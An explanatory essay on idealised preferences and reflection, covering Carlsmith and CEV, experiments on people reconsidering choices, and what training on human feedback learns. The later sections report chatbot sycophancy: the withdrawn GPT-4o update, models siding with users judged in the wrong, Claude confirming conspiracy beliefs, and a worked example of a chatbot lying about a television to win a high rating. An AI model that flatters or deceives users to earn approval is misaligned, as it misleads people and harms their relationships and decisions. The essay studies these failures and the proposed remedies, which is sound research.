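A Twitter user who wants to hear less from opponents might feel differently after a month of hearing only from allies. If the platform could work out what the user would want after reflection, it would have a reason to follow the user's clicks, their survey answers or neither. CEV and indirect normativity rely on the same idea on a much larger scale. But the idea works only if reflection leads to one answer. If the user could end up wanting either feed, depending on what they read and when, whoever sets up the reflection chooses the result.

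### What makes a procedure the right one

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith set out what bothered him about idealised preferences, which he had treated as his best guess about what makes things valuable. On the view he examines, something is valuable for a person if, and because, the person would favour it after some idealisation procedure. The "because" means that the value depends on the procedure's result, so we can't judge a procedure by how well it detects a value that already exists.

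Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its code. If we give Clippy more knowledge, we can read the slot to check that its goal hasn't changed. People have no such slot. A person's values are whatever comes out of the procedure for improving their knowledge, so we can't require that procedure to leave their values unchanged. Yet some procedures are plainly unacceptable, such as a blow to the head that makes the person want to eat bricks.

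It isn't always obvious which procedures to reject. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Carlsmith, who thinks of himself as an altruist, learns that it would convert him too. The novel looks like brainwashing to him now, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live. The procedure has to either include the novel or leave it out, and either choice favors one of these two views of it.

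One possible test for brainwashing is whether the method would have worked with any message. A speaker who could talk X into anything is a poor guide to what X values. The novel passes this test because its effect depends on its content. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and nobody calls that brainwashing.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure: without consulting the person's attitudes, based on the attitudes they have now, or based on the attitudes they would have if idealised.

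### Giving the ideal self all the facts

If we choose a procedure without consulting X, the obvious one is to give X full information. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Learning this would correct Alfred's mistake. Giovanni, however, believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He could learn all the facts about both cases without learning which belief to give up. Carlsmith takes from David Hume the point that if we can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts we have, we won't be able to work it out from the rest of the facts either.

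Two people could both have full information and still want different things, and so could two versions of the same person. Stopping reflection at full information has some appeal, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because someone who already knows every fact needn't hesitate in case they learn something new.

This can happen through *path dependence*, where the end point of reflection varies with the order of the steps. Suppose X would give 40% of a windfall to charity. Reading the egoist novel halves whatever share X favours, and a week of volunteering in a hospital raises it by 40 percentage points. If X reads the novel first, the share goes from 40% to 20% and then to 60%. If X volunteers first, it goes from 40% to 80% and then back to 40%. X has had the same two experiences either way. Writing $f(v) = v/2$ for the novel and $g(v) = v + 40$ for the hospital, the order would make no difference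 only if

$$f(g(v)) = g(f(v))$$

but the left side is $v/2 + 20$ and the right side is $v/2 + 40$. More reflection needn't help. If X kept alternating between the two, the starting figure would gradually stop mattering, but X would still want to give about 80% after each stay at the hospital and about 40% after each rereading. Real experiences don't change people by fixed amounts, of course, and someone who had been back and forth a few times might notice the pattern and settle on a figure. Nothing guarantees that they would settle on the same figure each time.

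A being with full information would also be very unlike the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. He says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and says that if asked whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is "no". The ordinary Joe could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He still has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien with a human ancestor. Carlsmith points out that we wouldn't consult a galaxy-brained version of a dog before deciding whether to put the dog down. Anyone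 who gives a galaxy-brained version of a person more authority than that needs to explain why.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed version of a person might be unable to compare the lives that person could lead. It would have to know what each life is like from the inside, and some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who grew up in an Amish community and has never seriously considered another way of life has an experience that a person who remembers living as a banker and a jazz musician can't have. A description of that experience isn't enough if it leaves out what matters about living it. Sobel considered letting the informed self live each life in turn, with its memory wiped in between, and then giving back all the memories at the end. But remembering a sheltered life alongside a hundred others may be nothing like living it, and the order in which the memories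 return might affect the informed self's judgment.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that the self doing the comparing needs a character. A timid person and a bold one could remember the same year at sea and rate it differently. If the ideal X keeps X's timidity, X's present limits influence the result. If the ideal X loses it, X can reasonably ask why this other person's opinion should count. Neither argument rules out learning more before choosing, since X can find out the effects of an eviction without living every possible life. But both count against assuming that "what X would want with full information" already has one definite answer.

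### Why idealise at all

David Enoch, who believes that some values exist whatever anyone thinks of them, asked in 2005 why people who deny this would want to count only the attitudes a person would have if calm and fully informed. We ask the time of someone who has a good watch and can see it clearly, because those conditions help people get the time right. Someone who believes in independent values can defend calm and full information in the same way. But if a person's attitudes create their values, there is nothing for calm to help them get right. Counting only calm attitudes then looks like a way to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that smashing an opponent's face is good for an angry squash player who wants to do it.

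Sobel replied in 2009 that a preference is for something as it really is. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, doesn't want to drink petrol, so anyone who cares about that person's preferences already has a reason to correct the mistake. This seems a good answer, and it doesn't depend on any independent values. But it justifies less idealisation than most proposals call for. It covers the case of Alfred and his robot, but it doesn't explain why X should be calm, empathetic or free of contradictions before X's wishes count.

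### Letting the person choose the procedure

X's own preferences might explain which version of X the procedure should use. If X admires calm people and distrusts what X thinks when angry, the procedure can use a calm X because X prefers it. CEV is similarly based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were.

Carlsmith objects that people can be as divided about how to reflect as about anything else. Someone may trust careful argument on some days and gut feeling on others, and telling them to resolve this by the best method of reflection is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it. He adds that people rarely have a plan for working out their values, though Yudkowsky and others sometimes seem to hope that people are already following one and that a computer would only need to finish the calculation. The kind of reflection people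 would set up may depend on the weather, their breakfast and the last book they read.

Even if X had a clear view about procedures, it is hard to see why that view should govern the rest of what X wants. Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, enjoys the thought of a colleague failing and wishes she didn't. We may be glad if she gets her wish, but the wish and the enjoyment are both desires of hers, and Watson's objection to giving higher-order desires special authority applies here too.

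X's preferred procedure would also become infallible, because X would use it to judge everything else they want and would have nothing to judge it by. That doesn't match how people treat their own methods. If X's favourite way of reflecting implied that X should abandon a close friend, X might conclude that something was wrong with the method. Some people would also choose bad procedures. A person might favour one that fixes their beliefs at the age of twenty and ignores any facts they learn later. We want to object that they wouldn't choose this if they had thought about it more.

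That objection appeals to idealised attitudes, the remaining option. This is circular unless we say how the person judging the procedure is idealised. We could require that X, having gone through the procedure, would endorse having done so. Carlsmith thinks this requirement is far too easy to satisfy. Anyone who can brainwash X into wanting only paperclips can also make X grateful for the brainwashing, and the egoist novel also meets the requirement, since its converts are glad they read it.

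Adding checks doesn't end the process. Suppose ten copies of Joe think for a thousand years, and a copy may take a step only if another ten would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. Joe wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another group to check the checkers. In ordinary life we stop when another check isn't worth the trouble. But we can't stop for that reason when defining what is valuable, because a longer process might overturn any answer we left unchecked.

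### How much disagreement we can live with

These differences might not matter in the end. Perhaps most careful procedures would bring X to roughly the same place, despite most differences in mood or breakfast. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. He also thinks idealised selves could be useful without agreeing on everything, just as the word "bald" is useful although nobody can say exactly how many hairs it allows. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to torture cats or spend a fortune on eating bricks, so he can call those things mistakes. An AI could act only where the plausible versions of X largely agree, as CEV does with humanity, but it would still need a way to decide which versions are plausible.

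Another reply is Christiano's idea of deferring to slightly wiser selves, which needs only "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". People could start by removing the danger of extinction and the worst kinds of conflict, but he expects the method to become less useful once they have fixed the most obvious problems. Even early steps can favour one side of a divided person, much as a change in a group's rules can favour one faction. Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody would have approved at the start, since a reader might endorse each page of the egoist novel after reading the one before.

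Armstrong worried that Christiano's simulated people might go wrong. In his 2018 exchange with Wei Dai, another participant replied that these people could foresee the dangers themselves, run part of their reflection in isolation, watch it from outside and fix any problems they saw. Armstrong called this an "almost fully general" way of passing every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, and he didn't trust strangers in a simulation to notice them at all, or to notice them before changing too much to care. Including more people would bring in more ideas, but it would also increase the risk that social pressure would make the group go wrong.

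The other participant asked why we are better placed to solve these problems now. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us better than those on our simulated selves, and that we agree more with our own values than with theirs. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical ones for later. His point about pressures is good, but his point about agreement is weaker, because the reflection was meant partly to find out whether our present values deserve that preference. Armstrong accepted a compromise in which we would think enough beforehand that the people who reflect start out knowing the most important considerations.

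Some people would defer to reflection as a bet. If careful procedures converge, a person gains by following them, and if they don't, every outcome is as good as any other and the person loses nothing. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral anti-realism, objected to this in a reply to Carlsmith. Someone who doesn't yet know what they care about may have little to lose, but a committed altruist who defers to an unfamiliar procedure and becomes an egoist would lose something by their current standards. Gloor suggests that such a person could use a cautious procedure to settle the questions they are unsure about, and protect the convictions they would rather not risk.

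Carlsmith ends up closer to existentialism than to the view he started with. He still thinks people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose to treat the opinions of hypothetical selves as authoritative. But he no longer thinks one of those selves settles what a person should value. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that this would be one more fact about the friend, who could still reject Voldemort's values. Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see how his actions affect other people. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. But as he imagines the ghost building a civilisation and becoming harder to understand, he trusts it less, and whether to keep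 deferring to it seems more like something for him to decide than something to find out.

Carlsmith admits that he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. Dai later asked him whether idealisation might serve only until philosophers understand morality better, as "believe what an ideal you would believe" might once have served for mathematics. Carlsmith said he had been drawn to that idea, since reflecting as well as we can seems sensible whatever morality turns out to be, but he no longer thinks "reflect as well as you can" is a well-defined instruction. On his view, an AI could show X what several wiser versions of X might say, but it would not be entitled to act on one version's answer if X refused.

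### Reconsidering a gamble

Nobody can run a thousand-year reflection, but psychologists and economists have observed people reconsidering their choices for a few minutes. Much of this work goes back to what the statistician Leonard Savage considered a mistake of his own. In 1952 Maurice Allais showed Savage two pairs of gambles, which Savage later described as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
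|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. That broke his own *sure-thing principle*, which implies that people should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever gamble they choose. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, and without them the pairs are identical. With $u$ for utility and $u(0) = 0$, a person who maximises expected utility prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 3 to gamble 4, under the same condition:

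$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.1\,u(2{,}500{,}000)$$

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) reconstruct how Savage changed his mind. He looked only at tickets 1 to 11, asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, and found that he wouldn't. He therefore switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. The table helped him by drawing his attention away from what had made the pairs feel different, which was that only gamble 1 guarantees a prize. Someone who thinks certainty is worth something extra could look at the same table and keep their original choices.

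In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of the problem, showed each of them an argument against their choice, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common response. The group was small and the money was imaginary, so Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number breaking it went from 60 to 61.

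Many of these people changed their minds, but the group as a whole came no closer to Savage's principle. Before the arguments, those who broke the principle were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one (gambles 2 and 3, in Savage's version). Afterwards, 50 had Allais's pattern and only 11 had the opposite. Reflection seems to have removed many of the choices that nobody had a good argument for, leaving mainly Allais's pattern and choices that follow Savage's principle, which both have one.

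Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to Savage. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One rule was transitivity, under which a person who picks A over B and B over C automatically gets A over C. Another was independence, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the person prefers. Allais's pattern breaks this rule. About 85% wanted each rule. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered opposite rules, such as one that picks C over A in the first example, and only about 10% wanted those.

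The students then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. The researchers showed the students each conflict between a rule and their choices and let them change either, both or neither. The table leaves out a few people who changed both, or who changed their choices but still broke the rule. The last two rows come from a shorter online version with 500 people.

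| Rule the person wanted but broke | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices, as Savage did. But over a third of the conflicts remained, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect this was partly because people got tired of revising. Online, however, people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as to fit independence, so some of them may have been following whatever rule they saw. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices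 to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If careful thinkers are the better guide to where reflection leads, this doesn't favour Savage's response.

Two later papers reduce what we can conclude from the original experiment. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence for only two of the six rules that people see their violations as mistakes. One is transitivity, and the other is that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even when shown the conflict.

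Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly opposite rules had made the sensible ones look better. They left the silly rules out, let everyone revise all their choices, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first is slightly better overall because it has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second has a 38% chance. However, if one of 20 particular numbers comes up, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30, so someone who hates regret might take the second. Where the pattern of revisions was clear, Herweg and colleagues classed about 70% of violations as intentional and 30% as mistakes. Some of the "intentional" violations may come from people who didn't understand the explanation of the rule, since they would also stick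 to their choices.

These experiments took an hour or less and involved small sums, so they are weak evidence of what people would conclude after years of thought. They are relevant to Carlsmith's worry about who designs the procedure, because whether people seem to regret breaking a rule depends on which rule it is, which arguments they read, and what the researchers present alongside it. To find out whether X would stand by an inconsistent choice, an AI could show X the case for changing it and the case for keeping it, though even that might not produce a stable answer.

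### Asking again and talking it over

People sometimes change their answers without any new argument. In a study reported in 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They put the same questions to the same people in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

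This measures the stability of quick answers, and reflection might well make them more stable. But a long reflection also contains many small decisions, such as which argument to consider next and when to drop a line of thought. Suppose it contains ten, and each has an 85% chance of going the same way if the person starts again on another day. The chance that all ten go the same way is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. Different decisions may still lead to the same conclusion, but the kidney experiment couldn't test whether they do.

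In public deliberation, people think more about an issue and discuss it with others. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. The voters received balanced briefing papers, talked in small moderated groups and questioned experts. A control group who stayed at home answered the same survey questions before and after. The attendees' views moved a long way, mostly towards those of the other party. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to come legally fell from nearly 80% to about 40%.

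The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused these changes, but it can't show whether the arguments, the briefing papers or getting on with opponents did. People might have moved again if they had spent another month on immigration, so their movement towards the middle doesn't necessarily mean they had reached the answer that more reflection would confirm.

Talking with like-minded people can move groups further apart. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. Afterward, the liberals gave more liberal answers in private and the conservatives gave more conservative ones. The discussions were much shorter than Fishkin's and had no briefing papers, so comparing the two experiments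 doesn't isolate the effect of whom people talk with. The Colorado result still counts against the hope that people will converge simply by talking things over. CEV's condition that people should have "grown up farther together" doesn't specify who grows up with whom, or in groups of what size.

Researchers can have a language model repeat a discussion with the arguments in a different order and no memory of the first time, which they can't do with a voter who has spent a weekend discussing an issue. In 2025 Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels posted on Reddit. When the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts, GPT almost never changed its verdict, while Claude and Gemini revised between 28% and 41% of theirs. When they answered in turn, GPT and Gemini tended to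 agree with the models that had spoken before them, so the order of speaking affected the verdicts.

That is path dependence after a few rounds of discussion, though companies have since replaced those models, and they weren't meant to represent a particular person. With a model of X, researchers could simulate X reading the egoist novel before volunteering at the hospital, then start again with the order reversed, and see how often both orders led to the same desires. Different results would give X a reason to distrust either one. Even if the results matched, X would still need to know whether X's own desires would change in the same way, and the longer the simulated reflection, the less there would be in X's actual life to check it against.

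## What training on human feedback learns

RLHF relies on a person's choice between two replies, which is much quicker than reflection. Developers now also use training data generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* The result of training on this feedback depends on what people express when they pick a reply, and on whether they would still pick it later.

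### From a click to a score

Suppose X promised to repay their sister £200 this month and bought a phone instead. The sister is furious, and X asks a chatbot who is in the wrong. Reply A says that everyone has to put themselves first sometimes and that the sister is overreacting. Reply B points out that X broke a promise the sister may have been relying on, and suggests ringing her today to agree a repayment date.

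A paid rater sees the two replies side by side. The rater has never met X, has instructions to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and has many more comparisons to get through. After a quick read, the rater clicks on one reply.

The rater's click is actual conduct, but it is a choice between two pieces of text, so it is poor evidence of what X or anyone else would do about the money. A rater who cares about helpfulness also has to predict whether X will make the call and whether the sister will be willing to talk, because Reply B helps only if both happen. If X is the rater, X is partly predicting their own behavior, and may be as wrong about making the call as other people are about buying daffodils.

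The guidelines also require raters to judge what is right. A rater who finds reply B preachy may still pick it because the guidelines require honesty. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite research in which annotators who believed they were shaping an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. They also cite evidence that raters interpret principles such as helpfulness differently. They see ratings as more like survey answers than observations of a stable preference.

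A reflective preference can also influence which response X picks. X may, on reflection, want to be someone who keeps promises, and pick B for that reason. But nobody has asked X to reflect, and X could just as easily pick A because it is nice to hear. A rating is even less likely to express an idealised preference, because the rater knows nothing about the quarrel except what X typed. So a rating is usually an immediate judgement of a text, combined with a guess about consequences and, for paid raters, an attempt to apply the developer's standards.

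The reward model doesn't separate these ingredients. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each reply has a fixed score, and raters who disagree are giving noisy reports of the same gap. Suppose 100 people with quarrels like X's rate the two replies, and 65 pick A. The best-fitting gap is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{65}{35} \approx 0.62$$

Now suppose the same people answer again a month later. Many who took A's advice have a sister who no longer speaks to them, and only 30 of the 100 still prefer A. The gap is now $\ln(30/70)$, or about $-0.85$, so B is ahead. A million more quick ratings would give the developers a more precise estimate of the earlier gap, 0.62, but wouldn't show them that people would change their minds.

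Training on the scores can then make the chatbot much more one-sided than the raters were. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for departing from the original chatbot, whose probabilities of giving the two replies are $\pi_0(A)$ and $\pi_0(B)$. The chatbot that best balances the scores against the penalty gives them in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

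If the original chatbot gave each reply equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, the ratio is $e^{3.1}$, or about 22 to 1. The trained chatbot would choose A over B 96% of the time, although 35% of the raters preferred B even before they knew what would happen.

### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model's replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

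OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the company rates each response using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

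X's two replies show how this might happen. Suppose the candid reply scores 0.5 higher on the main signal, and the flattering one scores 0.62 higher on users' thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings count half as much as the main signal, the candid reply still scores higher overall, by 0.19. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.12. Only the weighting has changed, and the thumbs ratings may still be useful for most other questions.

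OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It still released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials go well.

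In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is plausible, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. The company's account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

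User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem within two days of the full release. People may like most of a chatbot's replies one at a time and still dislike its character after using it for a while. A thumbs-up on a single reply records only that they liked that reply.

### Advice that people rate highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic advice affects people who ask about quarrels like X's. They first found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

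In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of two versions of GPT-4o, the first instructed to treat their actions as justified and the second to treat them as unjustified. The table shows how the first group's answers differed from the second's on seven-point scales. The last two figures come from the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

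| Asked straight after the chat | Difference when the chatbot sided with the user |
|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's responses | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot also trusted it more. They praised it for being objective and fair about as often as the other group did theirs, so they don't seem to have noticed that it was taking their side. Its effect may be partly due to it mentioning the other person in the conflict less often and saying less about that person's point of view.

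The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts taken from the Reddit forum and found larger effects on people's judgement. In one, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, so labelling a chatbot's advice as AI-generated probably wouldn't protect users from flattery.

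Training on these quality ratings would favour the agreeable chatbot. But the live experiment compared a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side. A more balanced adviser might have scored higher than both, so training on ratings would not necessarily produce a chatbot that flatters users. Some participants may also have been right about their own conflict, since nobody heard the other person's account. The imaginary conflicts partly avoid this problem, because the forum had judged that the person was in the wrong.

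Cheng and colleagues collected all the ratings immediately and didn't ask participants a month later whether they had apologised or still thought well of the advice. Someone who wanted sympathy that day may stand by a high rating, but someone who wanted an outside opinion may feel misled. The experiments show that people like advice that makes them less willing to mend a relationship, but not how many would, on reflection, have preferred different advice.

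### Conversations that people come to regret

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of such regret in real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it gives a person false beliefs, or leads them to make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs or to act against their own values. By values they mean the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, so their standard is closer to a reflective preference than to a momentary want.

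A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without researchers reading them individually. The classifiers looked for three things:

- Claude confirming a doubtful belief, such as a user's conviction that relatives were conspiring against them.
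- Claude delivering a moral verdict that a user had asked for, such as whether a partner was "toxic".
- Claude making decisions or writing messages on personal matters for users who then seemed to adopt them as they stood.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But when Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found some potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the category that includes X's question about the sister.

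They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But in the much smaller set of conversations where harm seemed to have already happened, the share was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. Some users who had acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

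This apparent contrast between immediate approval and later regret has several limitations. The classifiers used expressions of regret as one sign of harm, so lower ratings from these users are unsurprising. The conversations being compared came from different people, and users who rate conversations may not be typical. The data also can't show how the same user would have rated a reply that encouraged them to write their own message.

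The users who came to believe something false give more reason to doubt that later ratings will correct earlier ones. Some had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and such conversations received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Waiting for consequences before asking for a rating helps only if the user can recognise that a mistake caused them.

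A high rating for a conversation with potential for disempowerment isn't always a mistake either. Some people may want to hand over a decision and still be glad later that they did, as many patients are when they trust a doctor. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would make a chatbot more likely to give the disempowering replies that users favoured. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each prompt, they took samples of one, two or more of the 32 replies and selected the reply in each sample that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, these would be selected more often as the samples grew, but their frequency changed little. This reward model, which Anthropic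 had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, seems not to have shared the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't reduce the chatbot's existing tendency to give disempowering replies either. The language model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Asking raters a different question

The easiest remedy is to change the questions developers ask people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the program that learns from those choices. People compared two short stretches of driving in a simple game, where a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

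Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. On one path, it takes three moves to pick up two coins and ends up nine moves away. On the other, it drives three moves straight towards the destination. The first path scores $-3 + 2 = -1$ and the second scores $-3$, so someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the first. But if the vehicle then finishes the trip, its total will be $-1 + 50 - 9 = 40$ points on the first path and $-3 + 50 - 3 = 44$ on the second, so someone who judges the quality of the driving will prefer the second. If a learning program is designed as though people add up the points when they actually judge the driving, it will interpret their choices incorrectly.

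Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some people "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" People asked about immediate outcomes made choices that fitted the points-so-far rule significantly better. Asking about decision-making had only a slight effect, which could have been chance. Programs trained on the answers to either of these two questions learned to drive well more often. But in a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to focus people on outcomes instead moved them significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

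Training people to follow a rule worked better than rewording the question, at least in the game they trained on. But when people were taught to choose by adding up the points, a program trained on their choices, and built to assume they chose this way, drove worse than one trained on untrained people's choices. Raters can therefore choose more as the program assumes and still teach it a worse goal. People who learned the harder rule, about decision quality, also failed to apply it in a new game, perhaps because they were tired.

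In all these experiments, people already knew how many points everything was worth. The researchers tested how well people could communicate a goal they had been given, and did not try to change the goal or find out whether anyone endorsed it. The method is useful because it produces a clearer rating, but X has no table showing how many points honesty and comfort are worth.

A developer could still use the idea to ask about a wish. Instead of "Which reply is better?", the developer could ask X "Which reply would you want a friend to give you?" or "In a month, which reply would you be glad to have had?" Khambatta and colleagues got different recommendations by asking what people would ideally want to read, so the wording might well matter here too. X would still have to guess how the quarrel will turn out to answer the question about next month.

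### Showing raters the consequences

Raters could also take more time, but careful judgements are expensive. In 2018 Owain Evans and colleagues tried to reduce the expense by predicting people's slow judgements from their fast ones. But a rater who thought for longer about the same two replies still wouldn't know how X's quarrel will turn out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, have raters judge a conversation after seeing what it led to. They argue that immediate feedback rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic. Suppose X wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 1 to X, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If X leaves the conversation believing with probability $q$ that a particular television has 8K, X expects buying it to be worth

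$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

The chatbot can raise $q$ by talking, but it can't change whether the television has 8K. If none of the shop's televisions has 8K and the chatbot says that one does, $q$ might be 0.9. X then expects a benefit of 0.8, rates the conversation highly, buys the television and gets a benefit of −1. An honest chatbot would leave X with a benefit of 0 and no benefit to look forward to when rating the conversation.

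In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS, a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and the outcome. A rater sees this outcome before saying which of two conversations was better. The simulated facts don't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. An inaccurate simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice, but it wouldn't reward the chatbot for deceiving the user about that advice.

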